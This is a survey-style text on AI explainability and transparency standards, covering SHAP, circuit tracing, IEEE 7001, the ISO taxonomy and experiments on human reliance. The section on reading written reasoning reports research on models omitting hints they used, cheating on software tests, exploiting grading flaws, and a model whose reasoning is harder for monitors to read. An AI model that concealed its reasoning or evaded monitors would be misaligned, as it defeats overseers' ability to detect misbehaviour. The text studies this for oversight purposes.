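Now suppose someone uses the SHAP value to judge whether risk rises or falls with debt near the applicant. Let the sensitivity be the chance of recognizing a rise, and the specificity the chance of recognizing a fall, each for the model on which the judge does worst. The theorem states that

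specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the judge recognizes rises at least 80% of the time, there is no guarantee of recognizing falls more than 20% of the time. Anyone could do as well by ignoring SHAP and answering "rises" at random 80% of the time.

The theorem concerns the worst models in a huge class, and the models people actually train may behave better, so the researchers also looked at average behavior. For randomly drawn curves of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, they proved that the sign of the SHAP value gives the wrong direction between a quarter and a half of the time under their conditions. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the real change in output with the change the explanations implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and methods that use the model's slope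 could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

These results undermine a common way of using SHAP values, although the values still divide the prediction correctly. The paper cites a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion does not follow. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing what a change would do by making it and running the model again, many times if necessary. The bank can do this for the applicant's late payments with a single query.

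### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) defend explanations with a different kind of test. They argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it.

The simplest case is a partial dependence plot. To draw one for late payments, a program sets late payments to the same number for every past applicant, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other numbers. To rebuild a prediction, it starts from the overall average and adds the effect that each curve gives for the applicant. For the two-input network above, this produces:

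| Applicant | Network | Rebuilt from the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Two late payments, debt 38% | 33% | 28% |
| No late payments, debt 38% | 13% | 18% |
| Two late payments, debt 30% | 9% | 14% |
| No late payments, debt 30% | 9% | 4% |

The usual score for such a match is *R*², which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a predictor that always gives the average. Here it is 0.75. With the bank's limit of 25%, the rebuilt predictor also makes the same decision as the network in all four cases. But its curve for late payments adds 10 points whatever the applicant's debt, whereas the network adds 20 at high debt and none at low debt. An explanation can therefore reproduce a model's predictions well and still be wrong about how the model treats each applicant.

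Selbæk and Hammer ran the test on 13 real datasets with four kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks. They split each dataset into training and test cases 20 times. SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time, so for these methods they sorted the cases by the value of each input, divided them into up to 20 groups and averaged the explanations within each group, which gave a curve for each input. They fitted only the overall level to the outcomes, so a good score had to come from the explanation. When they shuffled the values along the curves, the rebuilt predictors did worse than always predicting the average.

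The AUCs below measure predictions against the real outcomes on the datasets with yes-or-no answers. The last column compares the rebuilt predictions with the black box's outputs on all 13 datasets.

| Predictor | AUC | *R*² against the black box |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 | |
| Additive model trained on the data | 0.900 | |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.798 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.702 |
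| Linear model trained on the data | 0.883 | |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.540 |

They conclude that the evidence leans against Rudin's advice to avoid black boxes. The black box is more accurate than the additive model, and its explanations convey nearly as much about the task.

The first half of this is sound, since the black box's lead of 1.7 points is in line with the gaps on other tabular data and is large enough to matter. But the rebuilt predictor is slightly less accurate than the additive model, so the SHAP curves cannot contain whatever makes the black box better. Selbæk and Hammer attribute that advantage to interactions, such as the one between debt and late payments, which no sum of separate curves can express. An auditor with the curves would see roughly what an additive model would have shown her, but the curves would omit part of how the bank made its decisions. If the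 bank had used the additive model, she could see the whole calculation.

The study also does not address the argument of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it tests averages over many people rather than what would happen if one person's data changed. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their test does not measure whether anyone could understand an explanation. An explanation spread over forty inputs could score well and still be useless. They also left out one dataset on which a rebuilt predictor failed so badly that its errors dominated the averages. Their additive model had no curves for pairs of inputs, and adding them might have narrowed the gap with the black box.

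Their most damaging finding is that some scores other researchers use to rate explanations are usually higher for worse explanations. They deliberately spoiled explanations and compared them with the originals on six scores, including their own. Three scores were higher for the original more than 95% of the time. Two others, which are higher when an explanation concentrates on a few inputs, were higher for the spoiled version about two-thirds of the time. A developer who uses one of those two scores to choose an explanation tool may well pick a worse one.

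### Tracing circuits in ordinary language models

SHAP and LIME treat a model as a sealed box, but a developer can also look inside. Weight-sparse training makes a model's circuits easier to find, but the most capable language models are dense. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers at Anthropic deal with this by building a more readable stand-in for parts of the model:

1. They train a component called a transcoder to imitate the blocks of the network that process each token separately. The transcoder does the same work with a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once, so each is more likely to have a recognizable meaning.
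2. They run a single prompt through the stand-in and record the active features.
3. They draw a graph that connects the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) explains, the strength of a connection combines how active the source is with how strongly it influences the target.
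4. They remove weak connections, group similar features and name them, since the full graph is too large to read.

The graph describes the stand-in model, so someone still has to check it against the original by switching features on and off. It is also built with the model's attention to earlier tokens held fixed, so it does not explain why the model attended to those tokens. When Anthropic (2025) released the tools for public use, it said the graphs "(partially)" reveal the model's steps. Its researchers reported that year that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

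Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for. Ideally, a circuit would be small, the behaviour would fail without it, and it would produce the behaviour on its own. They write that circuits rarely meet all three conditions, partly because models have several routes to the same answer and use some of them only in unusual cases. The unexplained 20 to 40% could be the part that matters for a safety check, since dangerous behaviour may also be unusual.

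They add that researchers often present hand-picked examples without reporting how many cases their method failed on. The published circuits therefore make tracing seem to work more often than it does.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read this text, and it often looks like an explanation. But the network computes each word in the same opaque way as any other output, so the text may leave out what determined the answer.

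Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In a hint test, they ask a question twice, once with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In an intervention test, they change the written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning.

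In hint tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned 25% of the hints it had used, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews further results, in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than other models, at least with hints that appeal to a user's opinion. But on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so a test with only harmful hints would have made its reasoning seem almost completely open.

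Later work found more reasons to distrust any single faithfulness percentage. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that faithfulness depends on where a hint appears and how the model receives it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that it also depends on the program used to check whether the text acknowledged the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports differences between the reasoning text and the final answer, which matters to users who see only the answer.

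Reasoning that is not fully faithful can still help to catch a model that misbehaves. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, measured how well a second model, the monitor, can do this by reading the first model's reasoning. They used three kinds of test:

- The researchers change something in the prompt that alters the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to detect its influence.
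- The model solves a problem with known methods of solution, and the monitor has to tell which one it used.
- The monitor has to predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a software test.

Their score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In a later post releasing most of the tests, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote that OpenAI already uses such monitoring to detect models that exploit flaws in how their work is graded.

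OpenAI's researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to get readable reasoning. A developer can often get the same performance from a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but its longer reasoning takes more computing for each answer, and that extra computing is the tax in this case.

That option may not last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint statement by researchers from several rival laboratories, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a "new and fragile" opportunity. Early evidence was fairly reassuring. Guan and colleagues found that the training runs they examined, including one for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, did not make reasoning much harder to monitor. OpenAI argued in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*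 that models' poor control over their written reasoning was a safeguard, presumably because it made hiding anything there difficult.

GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, weakened both grounds for reassurance. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's own report about the model, monitoring Astra's reasoning is substantially less effective than monitoring that of the earlier model Sol. Astra is much better than Sol at completing tasks without writing any steps, and at controlling the steps it does write. The commentary quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing". If the advances that make models more capable also let them work without written steps, having models reason at greater length will not be enough to keep their reasoning readable, and developers would have to hold back some capability.

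### Accepting results without an explanation

Scientists often trust an instrument without understanding everything inside it, because they can check its results in other ways. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, ask when it is reasonable to trust opaque machine learning in the same way. Their main case is the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. The team collects data faster than it can analyse them, so faster methods would help. It published an image from its 2018 observations only in 2024.

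They propose four conditions:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They test the method on problems that other methods have already solved.
4. The results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough when the method is applied to familiar cases, such as new observations of a known black hole at the usual resolution. Any other use also requires the fourth.

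Their example of success is a search for asteroids in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and an opaque image classifier learned from their work. It then found 2,487 possible new trails in the archive, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody needed to know how the classifier recognized a trail, because people could check the pictures themselves. That check was necessary, since about a third of the candidates did not pass it.

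PRIMO, a program that produced a sharper image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, is a more doubtful case. Its method is not especially opaque, but its results may be unreliable because the kind of simulation it learned from has known faults. PRIMO learned what black holes look like from 30,720 snapshots of simulations and used them to fill gaps in the telescope's data. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, no single simulation matches all eleven facts that astronomers used as tests. PRIMO's training also relied partly on a mass estimate from the original image, so agreement between the two images is not fully independent evidence. Doboszewski and Elder therefore advise against relying on details finer than the telescope itself could resolve.

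They think astronomers have little need for explainable models when these conditions hold. But they see good reasons to prefer readable models in criminal sentencing, because a person may have a right to know why a court decided as it did.

The conditions are also harder to meet when a model helps make decisions about people. Astronomers can look again at a suspected asteroid trail, but a bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. Even when outcomes are known, as they were for the pneumonia patients, new records can contain the same misleading pattern as the old ones.

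## Standards that set out who needs to know what

Suppose a hospital buys a triage model from a software company for its emergency department. When a patient arrives, a nurse enters the patient's age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen, and the model estimates the patient's chance of needing intensive care within a day. The nurse uses the estimate to help decide who sees a doctor first.

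The model gives a woman a risk of 3%, largely because her pulse is normal. She is bleeding internally, but she takes a beta blocker, a drug that can keep the pulse slow despite blood loss. The model does not account for medicines. She waits three hours and collapses. The company, the hospital, the nurse, the patient and whoever investigates the case all have good reason to want transparency, but they do not all want the same information.

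### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

In debates about AI, a transparent system is one that people can see into. Software engineers have long used the word for almost the opposite, a component whose details are hidden so that nobody has to think about them. In a distributed system, which runs on several connected computers, "location transparency" means a program can request a file by name without specifying which machine holds it. "Failure transparency" means that when one machine breaks down, another takes over and users carry on working.

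A single feature can make a system transparent in one sense and opaque in the other. If the hospital's main server fails, a backup might take over the triage model without changing the nurse's screen, which is what she needs at a busy desk. But if the backup still runs last year's version of the model and doesn't record that it took over, an investigator cannot tell which version produced the 3%.

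A good design hides the switch from the nurse and writes the server, the version and the time to a log for the investigator. This is better than showing everyone an on-screen warning at every switch, which nurses would soon click away without reading. Engineers can build both kinds of transparency into one system if they first decide who needs to see what.

### Transparency as a requirement

Engineers distinguish functional requirements, which state what a system must do, from non-functional ones, which state how well it must do it. Estimating a patient's risk is a functional requirement of the triage software, and doing so within two seconds is a non-functional one. In *Software Transparency* (2010), Julio Cesar Leite and Claudia Cappelli treated transparency as a non-functional requirement and divided it into accessibility, usability, informativeness, understandability and auditability.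 Improving one of these may not improve another. If the company published the triage model's code, outsiders could audit it, but the nurse would not understand her patient's score any better.

*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Maximilian Köhl and colleagues, 2019) counts information as an explanation only if it makes members of a particular group understand a particular aspect of a system in a particular context. The requirement "The triage model shall be explainable" names no group, aspect or context, so nobody can test it. A testable version might read: "Within 20 seconds of opening a score, nine in ten triage nurses can name the measurement that affected it most and one important fact that the model leaves out." The hospital could test this with 30 nurses and count how many succeed.

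Transparency can conflict with other non-functional requirements, such as security and privacy. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a transparency standard then in draft, that secrecy is often a first line of defence in security and that explanations can reveal personal information. A log detailed enough to explain the woman's score would contain her health data, and a published formula could help people exaggerate their symptoms to jump the queue. Explanations also take time to read. A nurse who sees 200 patients' scores a day and takes 15 seconds to read each explanation spends 50 minutes a day reading them.

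### What each party needs in the triage case

The table lists the decision that each party has to make and the information that would help with it.

| Who | What they decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the model is sound and what to fix | Training data, errors for each type of patient, and reports of missed cases from hospitals |
| Hospital | Whether to buy the model and for which patients to use it | Accuracy on its own patients, a comparison with current practice, excluded uses, and notice of updates |
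| Nurse | Whether to follow this score | The measurements that affected it most and what the model leaves out, readable in seconds |
| Investigator | What caused the harm and who could have prevented it | The inputs, score, model version and time, and what the nurse saw and did |
| Patient | Whether to accept the wait, speak up or complain | The fact that a model affected her place in the queue, the data it used, what to do if she feels worse, and whom to ask |

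IMDRF (2025), an international forum of medical device regulators, makes the same distinction in general terms, holding that manufacturers, regulators, healthcare providers, users and patients need to understand medical software "to differing extents". In *Example of building and presenting an explanation of a cancer diagnosis*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, uses the example of a hospital that gives patients priority information on the reasons for the result, its effects and the next steps, who is responsible, and how safe and accurate the system is. Only the first is about how the model reached its output.

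Groen, Deters and colleagues report that users need far more from explanations than a justification of what a system did. A nurse who has typed a temperature of 73 instead of 37 mostly wants to know how to correct the entry.

One document cannot meet all these needs, most obviously because they arise at different times. The hospital needs its information before it buys the model, and the nurse needs hers while a patient stands at the desk. The investigator needs a record of one evening, which no manual can contain. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because giving a patient the same log that an investigator is allowed to read could expose other patients' data.

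The right amount of detail also depends on the audience. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern* proposes a standard for good transparency based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. A developer may need more detail than a table of error rates for forty types of patient, while a nurse may need far less.

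*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) also separates "machine transparency", which concerns the system's inner workings and outputs, from "assurance transparency", which concerns the human decisions around it. The investigator needs both, because even a perfectly readable model would not show who at the company chose to leave medicines out of it, or who at the hospital accepted that choice or failed to notice it.

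### IEEE 7001 and its graded levels

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard that turns such needs into requirements. The engineering body IEEE (2022) approved it in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. It applies to "autonomous systems", a term that covers anything that can make decisions in response to data, with varying degrees of human intervention. Winfield and colleagues' examples include robots, chatbots, loan recommendation systems and medical diagnosis software, so the triage model would qualify.

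The draft defined transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision or action, and in a form that is meaningful to that stakeholder. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can use. There are five groups of stakeholders:

- **Users** need to understand what the system is doing and why.
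- **The general public and bystanders** need to know that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects about them.
- **Certification agencies** need evidence of how the developer tested the system. At higher levels they may need the source code and details of the training data.
- **Accident investigators** need a record of what happened and, ideally, of how the system made its decisions.
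- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** need to interpret the investigators' findings, and may also need to know how the company manages quality and ethical risks.

Driverless cars show why investigators are a separate group. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* reports that the cars' recorders showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

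Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. The table compares the scales for users and investigators. The user levels come from *Mind The Gap* (2024), in which Schor, Norval and colleagues used a late draft of the standard and found no significant differences, for their purposes, from the published version. The investigator levels are Winfield and colleagues' shortened version for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
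|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
| 1 | Accessible information on general principles, with scenarios | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A dated log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
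| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of activity in a given situation | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and context | Tools for visualizing the log as well |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a system at level 4 also meets the first three. The users' levels were not cumulative in the draft, and a developer could provide an interactive guide instead of a manual. A higher level would not necessarily be more useful to the triage nurse. A level 3 explanation might have shown her that the woman's normal pulse lowered the score, but she would still have had to think of beta blockers. A level 1 leaflet with the warning "This score ignores medicines" might have protected the patient better.

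#### A specification for a hospital cleaning robot

Before building a system, developers can use the standard to write a specification that sets the level required for each group and explains why. Once a system exists, they or someone else can write an assessment of the level it has reached, with evidence. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the assessment with an imaginary robot teddy bear. It reaches level 1 for the public, for instance, because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up.

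Their example of a specification comes from nextVac, an imaginary maker of household vacuum robots that wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. The company first visits healthcare sites and talks to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. It then sets these levels:

| Group | Level required | What the company must provide, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide. The robot does only a few things, so it needs no function for answering "why" questions. |
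| Public | 1 and 2 | Lights and sounds that indicate what the robot is doing, visible cues to its sensors, and public information about stored data |
| Certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of the testing, and a simulation of the robot |
| Investigators | 3 | A log of high-level decisions without personal data. Reasons are not essential because the robot does only a few things and does not learn. |
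| Lawyers | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and complete records of all three |

After this, nextVac drafts the product design, carries out an ethical risk assessment and repeats the process until the design is acceptable. Usefully, the method requires the company to justify the levels it leaves out as well as those it includes.

The same reasoning leads to a different specification for the triage model. The model learned its behaviour from data, and its output depends on a combination of measurements, so nextVac's grounds for leaving reasons out of the log do not apply. The hospital also cannot keep personal data out of the log, because the patient's measurements are the model's inputs. The investigator therefore needs level 4, with strict limits on who may open the log.

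Level 4 is much easier to reach with a readable model. An additive model can log the points each measurement contributed, but for a neural network the company would have to log a post-hoc explanation, which may not be faithful. IEEE 7001 does not require readable models, but its higher levels are a reason to prefer them when the difference in accuracy is small.

#### How well the levels work

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group. The triage company could therefore write a nurses' manual, provide nothing for anyone else and call its product compliant. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading and want developers to report the result for every group.

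The five groups also fit the triage case imperfectly. The patient is hardly a user, since she never operates the model, and the levels for bystanders cover warnings and data collection rather than the reasons for a decision. A developer could still treat patients as users, because Schor and colleagues applied the user levels to one of the standard's own scenarios, which is about making credit scoring more transparent to loan applicants. But then one scale would have to cover both the patient and the nurse, who need different things. The standard mostly treats the hospital's managers as providers of transparency, because it counts buyers and operators among the "designers" who must supply it, although in practice a hospital often depends on the developer for its information.

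An early review for the European Commission found that the draft of IEEE 7001 covered the record-keeping requirements of the EU's proposed AI Act much better than those on transparency to users. On a scale from 0 to 1, *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation Landscape Update* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023) rated the draft's coverage at 0.75 for record-keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency to users. These scores are expert judgements rather than measurements, and some gaps reflect a different purpose, since the Act lists particular items for a system's instructions that IEEE 7001 does not.

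They also found that words such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible" needed more precise definitions, and that the highest levels depended on techniques that might not exist. A draft of another international specification, on explainability, acknowledged that it was still an open research question whether the explanations from a number of methods represent how a system reached its decision. Developers may therefore be unable to show that a "why" button gives true answers, although they can easily show that the button exists.

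Schor and colleagues tested whether designers, a term the standard uses broadly, could use the levels. They surveyed 40 developers, product managers and others, and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee considered one level, from 1 to 3, in one of the standard's scenarios, either credit scoring or online video moderation. Only four found the level appropriate, while half found it appropriate under certain conditions and about a third found it inappropriate.

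Of the 36 designers who answered the question, 30 called transparency important. But the designers' main complaint was that the levels were too vague to put into practice. One engineer with 30 years' experience considered whether he had provided "accessible information" and concluded, "Nope, can't answer that question." He wanted to know who the users were, what they needed to know and whether any of them had a disability.

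The sample was small and mostly from young European companies, and the interviews took place before the standard came out. Still, the engineer's objection rests on a real difference between the two scales. Most of the investigators' levels describe something that is either present or absent, such as a timestamped log. Whether information is accessible depends on the reader, so a developer can find out only by testing it on the people who need it, as Köhl and colleagues' definition implies.

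Winfield and colleagues hoped that narrower standards, for example for healthcare, would fill in such details. IEEE lists no further active projects for the group that wrote the standard, so hospitals have to work them out themselves.

### A shared list of what could be disclosed

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC took a different approach. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), also known as ISO/IEC 12792, classifies the kinds of information that someone could disclose about an AI system. It has four parts, which would cover the triage model like this:

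- **Context** covers the system's relation to society and the environment, such as how the model changes nurses' work and how much energy it uses.
- **System** covers intended and excluded uses, limitations, logging, testing and comparisons with alternatives. A warning that the model ignores medicines belongs here.
- **Model** covers the type of technology, the features taken from the data, the training procedure and how correct the results are.
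- **Dataset** covers where the patient records came from, how the developer prepared them, and their known biases.

The draft, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), treats datasets separately on the grounds that developers can reuse the same one in several systems. The final version has a section on constraints on disclosure that is not in the draft's table of contents.

A shared list like this helps most when one organisation passes information to another. If the hospital asks for the model's "functional limitations" and "precluded uses", the developer knows what to send, and the hospital can compare rival products item by item. But a list of possible disclosures does not determine whether the warning about medicines should appear on the nurse's screen or only on page 90 of a technical file.

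A companion document, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), addresses that question more directly. It sets out separate aims of explanation for different parties, including developers, users, auditors, authorities and "subjects". The patient belongs to the last group, while IEEE 7001 has no separate group for her.

AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools, need a longer record than a model that produces one score. Suppose the hospital replaces the triage model with an agent that reads the patient's file, orders a blood test, waits for the result and books a bed. If it books the wrong bed, the mistake could have come from the file, the plan, the test result or something the agent stored earlier, so an explanation of the final booking alone might miss the cause.

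*Transparency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, proposes a standardized record for such cases, called a Minimal Explanation Packet. The packet is not yet a standard. The survey's list of what may need to be visible includes an agent's goals, beliefs, plans, memory, use of tools, policies and outcomes. It also distinguishes information needed at the design stage, during the work and afterwards, and names end users, developers, auditors, regulators and third parties as the audiences. The survey found large gaps in methods for interpreting agents' memory and use of tools, so a developer could log every action the hospital's agent took and still be unable to explain some of them.

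### Whether proven accuracy is enough

All these standards assume that people should be able to learn something about how a system reaches its results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London challenged the idea that medicine should value explanations above accuracy. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and that they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilizes mood. They use these drugs because experience and trials have shown that they help.

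London added that plausible explanations have often misled doctors, since a treatment can make sense in theory and still fail in a trial. Doctors may similarly mistake the associations in a readable model for causes. He concluded that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain could harm patients, and that regulators should restrict each system to tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

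To illustrate the loss he had in mind, suppose 200 of the emergency department's next 10,000 patients will need intensive care. An opaque model identifies 170 of these patients and a readable one identifies 162, with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that chooses the readable model has to believe that its readability will save at least eight patients in some other way.

The asthma rule in the pneumonia records shows that a model can score well on past records because of a pattern that would be dangerous to act on. This does not refute London, since a trial in which doctors used the model might reveal the danger. But a high AUC on old records is not the kind of proof we have for aspirin. Until someone runs such a trial, reading the model is one of the few ways to find the fault.

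The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can change when a hospital treats older patients or records blood pressure differently, and developers update their models. A trial of last year's version at a different hospital is therefore weaker evidence than a trial of the same tablet, and a hospital that uses a model has to keep checking its results.

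Average accuracy is also of limited help to the nurse, who has to decide about one patient. Doctors know from experience and trials which patients should not take aspirin. The nurse needs the equivalent for the triage model, such as a warning about patients on beta blockers. This requires less than explaining every score, and careful testing on different types of patient could provide it without examining the model's inner workings.

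Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch raised a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021). They argued that patients should share in decisions about their care, and that doctors who don't know why a system recommends something can't give patients the reasons they need. This objection is strong when a patient must choose between surgery and drugs, because the right choice depends partly on what she values. It is weaker for triage, where she has few choices to make and needs a doctor quickly.

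London's argument is therefore most convincing for deciding which model to buy, when someone has tested the candidates in real use. Transparency is still necessary. The hospital needs the test results, the type of patients tested and the excluded uses, and after a collapse the investigator needs the log, but they can get all of this without a readable model.

### Disclosure that serves the discloser

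Even true and relevant information may mainly benefit whoever provides it. The computer scientist Adrian Weller warned in *Transparency: Motivations and Challenges* (2019) that the people who receive an explanation may not be the ones who benefit from it. An online shop, for example, may explain a recommendation to get the customer to buy the product. The triage company could likewise add a fluent reason to each score because nurses who see reasons accept more scores, and hospitals renew contracts for products their staff use. If the nurses also accept more of the wrong scores, the explanations have helped the company and harmed patients.

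In *Seeing Without Knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford described how transparency can also fail when an organisation releases so much material that nobody finds the important part, or when the people who receive it have no power to act on it. Suppose the triage company mentions the missing medicines on page 143 of a manual. After the woman collapses, the company can say that it told the hospital, and the hospital can say that it gave the manual to the nurse, so each disclosure moves some of the blame to someone less able to fix the model.

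Standards can make this worse if companies have too much say in writing them. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) predicts that industry's influence on standards bodies will lead them to favor transparency that helps companies demonstrate compliance over transparency that empowers users. IEEE 7001 gives developers similar influence, because the company that builds a system can also choose its transparency levels. Even nextVac, which Winfield and colleagues present as a responsible company, consulted no patients before it set the levels for its hospital robot, though it did consult staff, managers and contractors.

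Requiring information to be honest prevents some abuses, but the warning on page 143 would meet that requirement. A stricter standard would require that nine in ten nurses know about the missing medicines after training, which the company could not achieve by adding pages. For patients, even a test of understanding may not be enough. A woman who understands that the model ignored her beta blocker is no better off unless someone at the desk has the authority to move her up the queue.

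## Experiments on whether explanations help people rely on a model correctly

Researchers test whether explanations help people judge when to trust a model by giving them cases with known answers, along with advice from a model that is sometimes wrong. Only some participants also get an explanation, and the researchers compare how the two groups respond to good and bad advice.

### Measuring reliance

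Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. A user follows it in 77 of the 80 cases where it is right and in 18 of the 20 where it is wrong.

| | User follows the model | User overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | 77 | 3 |
| **Model is wrong** | 18 | 2 |

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of a model's wrong answers that people accept. This user accepts 18 of the model's 20 wrong answers, so her overreliance is 90%. She also rejects three right answers, which is called underreliance. If she correctly replaces the two wrong answers she rejects, she and the model together get 79 right (the 77 right answers she accepts plus her 2 corrections), one fewer than the model alone.

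A person working with a model does better than the model alone only if she corrects more wrong answers than she rejects right ones, and this gets harder as models improve. If the model were right in 95 of 100 cases and she still rejected about 4% of its right answers, she would lose nearly four correct answers. She would have to correct at least four of the model's five mistakes to come out ahead.

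Now suppose an explanation persuades her to follow the model every time. The score rises from 79 to 80, although she no longer catches any mistakes. Researchers who measured only the pair's accuracy would count the explanation as a success. This is a particular risk when the model is much more accurate than the people, because anything that makes them follow it more often then raises their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies of people working with explained advice, and in every one the model would have done better alone. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model was right 87% of the time.

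A test that includes only good advice has the same weakness. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, as it acknowledges, so more agreement with the advice could only have improved the results.

When the answer is a number, such as a price, researchers can measure how far people move towards the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a standard measure called weight of advice:

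weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If someone first values a flat at $800,000, sees the model's estimate of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000, the weight is 0.5 because she moved halfway to the model's estimate. A weight of 1 would mean she adopted the model's estimate. We can't tell whether either weight reflects good judgement without knowing how accurate the model was.

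### Doctors and data scientists

In a study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, a University of Michigan team tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. The team gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and chest X-rays, and asked them to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw two cases without a model's advice and six with it. In three of those six, the advice came from a version of the model that the team had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also got explanations based on the X-ray images.

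Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations may have reduced this loss by about two points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may not have helped at all.

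*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people need ways to verify outputs more than they need explanations, and cites the 9.1-point loss as evidence. But the loss was larger without explanations. The experiment shows that explanations failed to protect clinicians from a biased model, but it gives no reason to think that the explanations did harm.

In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the study's first author, Sarah Jabbour, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. That is hard when an explanation marks an area of an image without naming what the model found there. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature in the marked area will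 assume the model used it, which may not be true.

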